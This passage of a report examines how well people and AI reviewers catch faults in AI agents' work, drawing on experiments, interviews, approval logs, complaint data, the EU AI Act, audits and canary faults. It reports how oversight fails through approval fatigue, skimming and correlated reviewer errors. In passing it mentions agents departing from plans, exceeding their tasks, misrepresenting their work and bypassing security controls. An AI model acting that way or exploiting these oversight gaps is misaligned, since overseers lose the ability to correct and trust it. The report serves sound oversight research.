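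The disclosure was also unusually informative. Participants learned how many of the five guesses in front of them were right, whereas a company can usually publish only an average over its own test tasks. Participants could also simply keep their own guesses. A user who knows that her agent gets one job in five wrong still has to find out which jobs those are, and she may have no answer of her own to use instead.

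#### Recruiters with better or worse AI

Knowing that an AI is good may make people careless. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to invite for an interview. Only the candidates' maths ability counted. Dell'Acqua knew it from an international survey of adult skills, but the applications didn't state it directly.

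The recruiters worked alone or with one of three grades of AI, and they knew which grade they had. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* puts the accuracy of the three at about 99%, 85% and 75%. Recruiters with lower-quality AI spent more time on each application and followed the AI's recommendation less automatically. They also got better at working with it during the experiment. According to Dell'Acqua, they assessed applications more accurately than recruiters with higher-quality AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects.

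The institute calls the results "clear and striking", but the difference in accuracy is tiny. The economist Jason Collins worked out these figures from the paper's results, as Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, explains:

| AI | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Worse | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% |

On these figures, recruiters with the worse AI averaged less than half an extra correct decision across 44 applications. The difference was statistically significant, and only barely, on just one other measure, which accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The older finding that people catch more failures when automation is less reliable also makes the effect on attention plausible.

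Carelessness alone also can't explain the figures. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right 85% of the time. Recruiters in that group were right 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled the AI often, and mostly wrongly. Dell'Acqua also presents a mathematical model in which better AI can lead to worse decisions, but for simplicity he assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. Recruiters without AI were right only 72.3% of the time, so extra effort helped much less in this task than he assumes.

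It is also unclear what made people more careful. Collins notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several ways besides the percentage. The better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that people hardly respond to the difference between 75% and 85%. If so, the wording may have mattered more than the number. A company could then perhaps keep users alert by describing a good AI's mistakes more prominently.

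For agents, the effect on attention probably matters more than the result about accuracy. The maths score wasn't in the application, so closer attention could not have revealed it. But a careful user can find a payment in the wrong file, so the extra checking that a worse reputation prompts should help more with agents, provided the user chooses a check that could expose the fault.

### When faults are rare

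In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the AI's accuracy differed by at least 30 points between tasks, and the grammar assistant was wrong seven times out of ten. Differences between real agents may be much smaller, and users of a good agent see few failures to learn from.

Suppose a user expects a certain failure rate and the true rate is twice as high. A standard calculation gives the number of results she needs for an 80% chance of discovering this, at the usual 5% threshold:

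| Expected failure rate | True failure rate | Results needed if she learns every outcome | Results needed if she catches 40% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 35 | About 110 |
| 10% | 20% | About 85 | About 235 |
| 5% | 10% | About 185 | About 480 |
| 1% | 2% | About 980 | About 2,500 |

The numbers in the last column apply only if she knows she catches only 40% and allows for it, and never mistakes good work for bad. Even the smaller numbers are large for an individual. For example, she would need about 250 deals with each agent to notice a weaker negotiator. The tasks must also be similar enough to count together, so a user who alternates between contracts, spreadsheets and travel bookings would need a separate count for each.

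A person who delegates five tasks each working day would need about 39 weeks to discover that an agent fails 2% of the time instead of 1%, provided she learned the outcome of every task. If she caught only 40% of the faults, she would need nearly two years, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

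## What field studies, usage records and surveys show

Field studies, usage records and surveys show how much people check an agent's work, how they check it, and whether those checks could expose the faults that people missed in the experiments. Nobody can calculate what share of an agent's faults users catch at work, because nobody there has a complete list of them.

### What developers say they check

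For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve used agents every day, 13 had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did all three researchers. The interviews lasted about an hour, and the researchers relied on what developers told them rather than watching them work.

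Much of the supervision happened before the agent started. Developers wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and agreed on a plan with it. They often split a job into pieces small enough to test separately. Once the agent was running, they rarely watched it, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the pieces were small and finished quickly.

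When developers did step in, it was often because of an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent that had gone off track didn't help, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

In the interviews, developers talked more about reviewing finished code than about any other kind of supervision. How carefully they reviewed it depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. This roughly fits the model of rational checking, since a fault in a prototype does little harm.

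Reviewing was also slow, partly because the developers hadn't written the code. One wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code handled it. Asking the agent for a correction created more work, because the agent might also have changed other parts of the program, so the developer had to read everything again.

To save time, developers used four shortcuts:

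| Shortcut | Example from the interviews | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the plan instead of the work | A developer looks at the plan and doesn't care what the agent does "in between" | Work that departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof | A developer has the agent run the tests and show the results | Any fault the tests don't cover |
| Skim | A developer looks over the names and inputs of the functions and asks whether each is needed | A fault inside a function |
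| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | A developer ships a feature in Go, a programming language new to them, because every line "looked legit" | Mistakes that only someone who knows Go would recognise |

The experiments give reason to doubt all four. In the Delft study of agents that carry out everyday tasks, people distrusted flawed plans no more often than sound ones. Even a sound plan guarantees little, because the agent can depart from it. Such departures made up 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted from Reddit posts. Every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the automatic checks. The developer who skimmed functions also compared the agent's actions with its explanation, but that wouldn't expose a mistake present in both.

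Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. If each agent is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time, assuming that two wrong answers always match. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the answer is right only 80% of the time.

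Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that no one could supervise completely, rather than as laziness. They didn't examine the code, so they don't know how many faults the developers missed. The developers were also better placed than most users because they had experience, generous budgets and small tasks, and the researchers expect other people to find supervision harder.

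### A laboratory that checked the method

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Like the developer study, it divides supervision into steering beforehand, monitoring during the work and auditing afterwards. Passi co-wrote both, so their agreement on these categories isn't independent confirmation. Unlike the interviews, the fieldwork includes cases in which experts traced what an agent had done wrong.

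The laboratory's team tests whether agents such as Claude Code can do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare, from video, how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the team's tolerance, so anyone who checked only the answer would have passed it. But when the team reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

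Made-up speeds show why the method matters when the number is right:

| | Speed of the fly the agent used | Speeds of the other four | True average | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First video | 14 | 8, 11, 17, 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Second video | 14 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 | 14 |

A user who compared the first answer with a known result would have wrongly concluded that the agent could be trusted with the second video. Most users, unlike this team, don't have a known result to compare with.

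Auditing the agent's steps exposed the fault, but it takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce one short answer, and their log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read.

A specialist can sometimes find an easier check. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has already gone wrong with the data.

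The plot doesn't show every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. If the leg switches between ground and air ten times in 100 frames, the shift mislabels ten frames, each next to a switch, and the plot still looks plausible. To find the fault, somebody has to know that this mistake happens and compare individual frames with their labels.

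Passi and Singh use this case to illustrate live monitoring, but they explain that the team ran the agents under fixed conditions and examined the results afterwards. The developers rarely watched their agents either, so the two studies provide little evidence about how well people notice faults while an agent is working.

People steering the agent beforehand had to decide how much to tell it. A sparse prompt gave it the goal, the data and the form of the result, while a detailed one added intermediate steps and ready-made pieces of code. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test.

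An ordinary user needn't worry about that, since she only wants the task done. But to write the detailed prompt, she has to know the method and foresee the mistakes. An instruction to average each fly separately might have prevented the shortcut, but someone would first have had to realize that the agent needed it.

### What approval records measure

Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve each action, such as running a shell command (a text command that controls a computer). Anthropic's usage records, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), show that users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic infers that many people approve by reflex.

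The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which are dangerous and should be refused. A careful user refuses 18 of the 20, plus 12 harmless ones by mistake. A careless user refuses 3 of the 20 and 27 harmless ones. Both have refused 30 requests and approved 97%. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know which requests were dangerous.

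Users also reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they don't approve everything. However, a rejected plan needn't contain a mistake, since the user may have changed her mind or realised that her instruction was vague. She also has to judge a plan only once per task, whereas permission requests can interrupt her dozens of times a day.

#### One dangerous command

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic now uses by default instead of asking the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

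This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. People also tend to miss rare targets, such as a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. About 17% of testers refused the command when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the command, so the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who were clicking fastest all along.

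Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands either. If they did so 3% of the time, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse requests of any kind, then

*d′* = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

That would be slightly better than the 0.6 scored by the programmers who judged AI-written assertions, although those programmers caught 49% of the incorrect ones. On this assumption, the testers needed to be far more suspicious before they would refuse, but they weren't unusually bad at telling danger from safety.

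The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have cared less than developers would about their own files. The figures also come from Anthropic, which published them to justify replacing manual approval. The company reports that among real sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

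Permission requests also measure only a narrow kind of noticing, because their purpose is to check whether an action is safe, not whether the work is good. A command that writes a faulty refund rule to a file is safe to run, and a user who reads it carefully before approving it may still miss the fault. Another user may approve every request unread but review the finished code line by line.

#### More freedom and more interruptions

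Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions to see how much freedom users give their agents. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. An unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki puts the share at over 40% for people who have used Claude Code at least 750 times. It also reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

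Experienced users may have stopped approving each step and instead watch for trouble. But interruptions could also rise without users noticing more problems. A user who has to approve every action can refuse the bad ones, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she turns off the approval requests, interrupting is her only way to stop the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that some of the growth in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the default settings to their taste.

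A low rate of intervention is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate rose, according to the same repost. Staff may have had less to correct, or they may have looked less closely because the agent had been doing well.

The median turn lasts 45 seconds, according to the jc-aiwiki summary, so a user could watch a typical one from start to finish. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and users are much less likely to watch those throughout.

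### When many users noticed a decline

The evidence so far suggests that individuals miss a great deal of bad work by AI agents. But large numbers of users have twice complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic confirmed both times that it had.

Users began complaining about Claude's responses in early August 2025. Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The complaints became more frequent and persistent by late August, and in September Anthropic announced that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently made the responses worse.

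The following spring, users complained about Claude Code for weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three separate changes, all resolved by 20 April. The changes did not affect the language model's programming interface.

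One of the changes was meant to save time when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. Willison (2026), a software developer, explains in a blog entry on Anthropic's post that a bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive.

When an agent starts forgetting things, a user can't tell whether the product has changed, her instructions were unclear or the task was unusually hard. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes users who assumed for weeks that they were causing the problem. When thousands of people have the same problem at once, unclear instructions and hard tasks become less likely explanations.

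Even large numbers can hide a decline if it affects only some people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each of the three changes reached a different share of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. Suppose a product has 10,000 users, and 1% of them complain in a normal week. A bug then affects 500 users and triples their rate of complaint:

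| | Complaints in a normal week | Usual variation | Complaints with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 users | 100 | About ±10 | 110 |
| The 500 affected users | 5 | About ±2 | 15 |

The company sees 110 complaints instead of 100, which could easily be chance. If it knew which 500 users were affected, it would notice their complaints rising from 5 to 15. An affected user would find the problem even harder to detect than the company does. Even if she knew that a bug had hit 5% of users, one week bad enough to complain about would raise the chance that she was among them to only about 14%. She would learn more by comparing experiences on online forums with people who use the same features.

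Forums also make complaints less independent. Someone who reads that Claude has got worse may start to blame it for ordinary failures, so complaints can lead to more complaints. These two episodes are known because Anthropic confirmed them. Nobody appears to have counted the times when users complained as much but nothing had changed, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Unlike people in the staff marketplace, users in these episodes had also used the same product when it worked better, so they could compare. Someone whose agent has always been mediocre can't make that comparison. The forgetfulness was also visible in the conversation, and a change that only produced more defects that were hard to see might have drawn far fewer complaints.

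### What users report and what they expect to notice

*Babysitting AI Agents*, by Mittal and colleagues, also draws on complaints. The researchers used an AI model to sort Reddit posts into 23 kinds of failure, and it identified failures in 4,367 of the 163,487 posts (2.7%). That percentage isn't a failure rate, since people post about agents for many reasons. The model also missed roughly a third of the failures in a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

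Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of complaints about agents that ignored instructions or departed from plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents that ran on, wasted resources or stopped too early grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so people gave them larger tasks. But the posts would look the same if agents departed from instructions as often as before in ways that were harder to notice, because people post only about the problems they notice.

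The researchers' survey of 73 experienced users in July and August 2026 has a similar limit. Participants rated 23 kinds of failure on how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. The two ratings had a rank correlation of −0.61, so participants generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. An agent bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness.

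This is worrying if people are right about what they would notice, but the survey didn't test that. Participants may also have rated some failures as serious because they seemed hard to notice, since a leak that nobody notices for months does more damage than one stopped within an hour.

Reports of past experience don't measure how common each kind of failure is, because people can report only the failures they noticed. Suppose two kinds of failure each happen once to 80% of users, who notice one kind 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time. In a survey, 72% would report having experienced the first and only 24% the second. In the actual survey, people more often reported the kinds of failure that were rated easier to notice (a rank correlation of 0.46). What participants recalled without prompting didn't indicate what they had experienced either.

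Participants who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point more noticeable than did those who only thought it plausible. The experienced group also considered it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to spot the failure and deal with it. But anyone who had suffered the same failure without noticing would have said they had never experienced it, so the experienced group included only people who had noticed it.

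Users' accounts show that noticing one failure can change what people check. Users often responded to a failure by rewriting their instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term measures they described. When an agent had misrepresented its work, they more often turned to checking the work themselves. One participant, whose agent had made changes well beyond the task, now always looks at the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

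### Believing that AI saved time

People may also misjudge whether AI has helped them. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, and measured how long the work took.

| | Effect of AI on the time taken |
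|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured effect has a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 39% more time, but even the lower end is far from what the developers believed. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it, a developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% must believe the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. She can time the 119 minutes, but she can't go back and do the same task without AI to learn whether it would have taken 100 minutes or 149.

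The same problem makes it hard to notice when an agent does worse than a rival would. The developers knew their own unaided work far better than most users know a rival agent's work, yet on average they misjudged whether AI made them faster or slower. But the trial measured speed, not whether they noticed faults, and it tested early-2025 tools with experts working on familiar projects. Many developers used AI as an assistant rather than handing over whole tasks.

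In a follow-up METR described in February 2026, the slowdown had probably disappeared. Developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. If AI helped most with those tasks, the true saving was larger. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. Developers' reluctance to give up these tools doesn't show how much time they save, since developers in the original trial also believed AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

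## What oversight can rely on when users miss failures

In experiments, programmers fixed only 39% of the silent defects planted in an agent's code, and people checking a web agent accepted nearly half of its wrong results. Yet many rules and products assume that a person who approves an AI's work will catch its faults. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, objects in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

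### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the AI Act (European Commission) requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. How much oversight is required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

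Article 14 names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not help much. In the experiment with compromised agents, people who said they often double-checked AI output noticed no more than anyone else. The article sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require anyone to measure how many faults overseers catch.

The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although it allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If two people each catch 40% of faults and their misses are independent, together they will catch 64% (1 − 0.6²). A second person helps less with a fault that nearly everyone misses. Only 1 of 12 programmers fixed the fault in the class timetable, and at that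 rate a pair would catch it about 16% of the time.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, set two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with high-risk uses. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the areas, which include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

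A system already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that not every AI system in the listed sectors is high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants could well be covered, but one that sorts a club's ledger or writes a billing function probably won't be. Users and companies therefore have to decide for themselves how to check most of the delegated work in the experiments.

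### The argument that oversight wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the usual kind of human "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent produces more material than its user can follow and keeps asking for approval, so she stops reading what she approves. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill and the knowledge of the task she needs to judge it. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, the agent learns to produce whatever a tired person will approve.

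The first step has the best support. In Anthropic's test, refusals of a dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% later, though fatigue may not be the reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to approve each action.

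Evidence for the second step comes mostly from other kinds of automation and AI use. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they would miss more faults in an agent's work. Practice can also make people better overseers. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after learning how well their first solutions had worked. People may get better or worse at oversight depending on whether they find out what they missed, which users at work seldom do.

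Mitchell and colleagues raise the third step as a possibility but did not observe it. The closest evidence is the disputed experiment in which training made a model's wrong answers harder to catch.

The position paper reports no experiment of its own. It lists more than twenty remedies, some of which are meant to keep the overseer alert and skilled. She might take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, regularly do the work without AI, or write down her own answer before seeing the agent's. The last remedy is a poor fit for delegated work, since someone who has already worked out what the aquarium passes would save has no reason to ask an agent. Other remedies limit what the agent may do without approval, or separate the person who checks the work from the person who benefits when it passes. An individual user can't separate these roles because she both checks the work and benefits when it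 passes.

### When light checking is reasonable

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt and that better tools will solve the problem. A more serious objection is that a user who reviews everything an agent does may save no time by delegating. With one of the Magentic-UI displays, people took longer to check an answer than they thought it would take to find it themselves. When a mistake would do little harm and is easy to undo, a user can reasonably just glance at the result.

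Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and want to save it for decisions that need it, so they don't ask for full review either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) goes further and argues that sending more decisions to a person can make a system less safe, because each request tires the reviewer. If the number of requests caused the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's figures, a filter that forwarded only a few requests would keep people as alert as at the start. It could then match a system that showed people everything by picking out just 30% of the dangerous commands (0.30 × 17% ≈ 5%).

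However, a user can undo a mistake only if somebody finds it, and she may build on it in the meantime. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the previous one, without telling the agents whether their work was right. Requests that started from faulty code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code, and the agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures. Finding a wrong figure is therefore more urgent in a ledger that the agent will use to prepare next month's accounts than in a draft that nobody will reuse.

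### Random audits

A company can accept most results after a light check and examine a random sample thoroughly. Suppose a share *p* of results is faulty and the auditor detects a share *h* of the faulty ones. Each audit then has a chance *ph* of finding a failure, and *n* audits all find nothing with probability (1 − *ph*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, that probability must be 5%, so

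*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ph*)

If 5% of results are faulty, a perfect auditor needs to examine 59 of them, and one who detects 40% of faults needs 149.

| Share of results that are faulty | Auditor detects 100% | Auditor detects 40% | Auditor detects 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 36 | 186 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 | 748 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 | 3,744 |

The last column roughly corresponds to the timetable fault.

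The formula assumes that audits are independent, so missing one failure doesn't make the auditor more likely to miss the next. This assumption fails if the agent keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the mistake is equally likely to be one that she detects 80% of the time or one that she never detects. Her average detection rate is 40%, but even after thousands of audits her chance of finding a failure is no more than 50%. Giving some of the sample to an auditor with different expertise would help more than enlarging the sample.

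Auditing a sample of results mainly shows whether the agent is reliable, and it leaves most of the faulty work in place. Suppose a company receives 1,000 results a month, 50 of them faulty. If an auditor detects 80% of faults by spending half an hour on each result, she needs to audit 74 results, which takes 37 hours, for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. On average she will find about three of the 50. A reviewer who spent five minutes on every result and detected 40% of the faults would find 20, but would need 83 hours.

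Mitchell and colleagues recommend audits but didn't test them with people. The experiments described earlier give an idea of *h* for short checks by one person. An auditor with more time should do better, as long as she uses it on a check that could reveal the fault.

### Review by a second AI

A second AI can review every result without getting tired. In an early OpenAI test of this approach, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to critique AI-written code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so people mainly helped by removing false alarms.

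Current models still miss many faults. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 changes that other agents had made to Django, a widely used web framework. All the changes had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5, at its default effort setting, accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes (47%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). Its *d′*, the measure of sensitivity used earlier, was about 1.6. Programmers judging AI-written assertions scored 0.6, but on different code with different faults.

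If one in six incoming changes were wrong, about one in eleven of those this reviewer accepted would still be wrong, which is a useful reduction for nine cents a review. But AI review can also be careless. At its lowest effort setting, the same model accepted 67% of the wrong changes and approved 18 of the 90 changes without any recorded reasoning.

The 47% figure may be too harsh, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers also work for a company whose software uses an AI reviewer of this kind. Cuadron and Gupta got worse results when they asked models whether finished code was correct. The models were right only 53% of the time.

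#### Shared blind spots

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. When picking the better of two answers, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

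Suppose two such models are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.08² = 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, the share is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%

When the two agree, they are wrong about 5% of the time instead of less than 1%, so a user who treats their agreement as proof will be wrong far more often than she expects.

Having work reviewed by a different model from the one that did it may help. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own code as more correct than identical code attributed to other models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly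 better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Some records of Claude's reviews are also unverified.

Even a panel of different AI models can miss a fault that takes specialist knowledge to recognise. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, but its detection rate for faults that required knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, Claude instead raised a concern about how the data was sorted and declared the code correct. Detection rates for four models from three families varied just as widely. The study used only a handful of functions.

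#### AI reviewers in use

AI reviewers sometimes check things that people wouldn't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers, and several were impressed that the AI had examined the underlying code. One wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code". Another thought the AI was right but admitted to not having gone through all the code, and so was taking the review on trust.

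In software projects, developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers', according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). They may have ignored good advice or rightly rejected bad advice. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code, perhaps because the most overloaded teams are the ones that adopt it.

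### Tests written before the work

Before the agent starts, a user can also decide how she will check its work. For the billing task, she might write down that a member who paid $50 and got a $50 refund should have a total of $0. The faulty function returns $50, so the test fails and reveals the silent defect. She only needs to think of refunds once, when considering what the function is for, and doesn't have to be suspicious of code that looks finished.

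The same approach works outside programming. Before an agent splits a ledger into files, the user can note the number of payments and their total. If a payment has lost a digit, the new files won't add up to the old total. A payment in the wrong file doesn't change the total, so the user would need another check to catch it.

How much tests help depends on who writes them. Cuadron and Gupta's agents wrote their own tests and submitted their work once these passed, but this barely reduced the number of faults they missed. The researchers then used tests that were hidden from the agents and based on ones the projects' human developers had written. After each failure, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. The share of chains that ended with fully working code rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke more things that had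 been working.

Tests written by people also miss failures. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 changes by agents that had passed a well-known set of tests, which people had screened for fairness. Stronger tests rejected 18.6% of those changes. Some of the stronger tests were too strict and required details nobody had asked for, such as a particular helper name.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* shows that even beginning students can often repair an AI's code once a test has failed. It is less clear how well ordinary users can write such tests in advance. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) studies agreements that set out what a coding agent must deliver. However, AI models did all 192 of its reviews, and the researchers call repeating the study with human reviewers the most important follow-up.

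### Known faults that measure the reviewer

A company can't tell from approvals alone whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before a missed failure reveals the problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who starts to miss them can take a break or hand over to someone else.

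The count also gives *h*, the detection rate in the audit formula. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted faults, her estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 61%. Across that interval, she would need between 97 and 271 audits for an agent that fails 5% of the time. If she also found six real faults, then at a detection rate of 40% there were probably about 15, and she missed about nine.

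These estimates are accurate only to the extent that the planted faults resemble real ones. Some faults in *Looks Fine to Me* were far harder to find than others, so a company that plants easy ones will overrate its reviewers. It could instead reuse real faults that were found after somebody had approved the work. It should also include results known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging everything. And it has to remove the planted faults before anyone uses the work.

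Researchers have often planted faults to measure how well people detect them, including in most of the experiments described earlier. It is less certain whether planting faults also keeps reviewers alert. In the visual search experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also raised false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge another drawback, that planting faults is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the detection scores to judge staff, reviewers have a reason to look for planted faults instead of real ones.

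### Two agents on the same task

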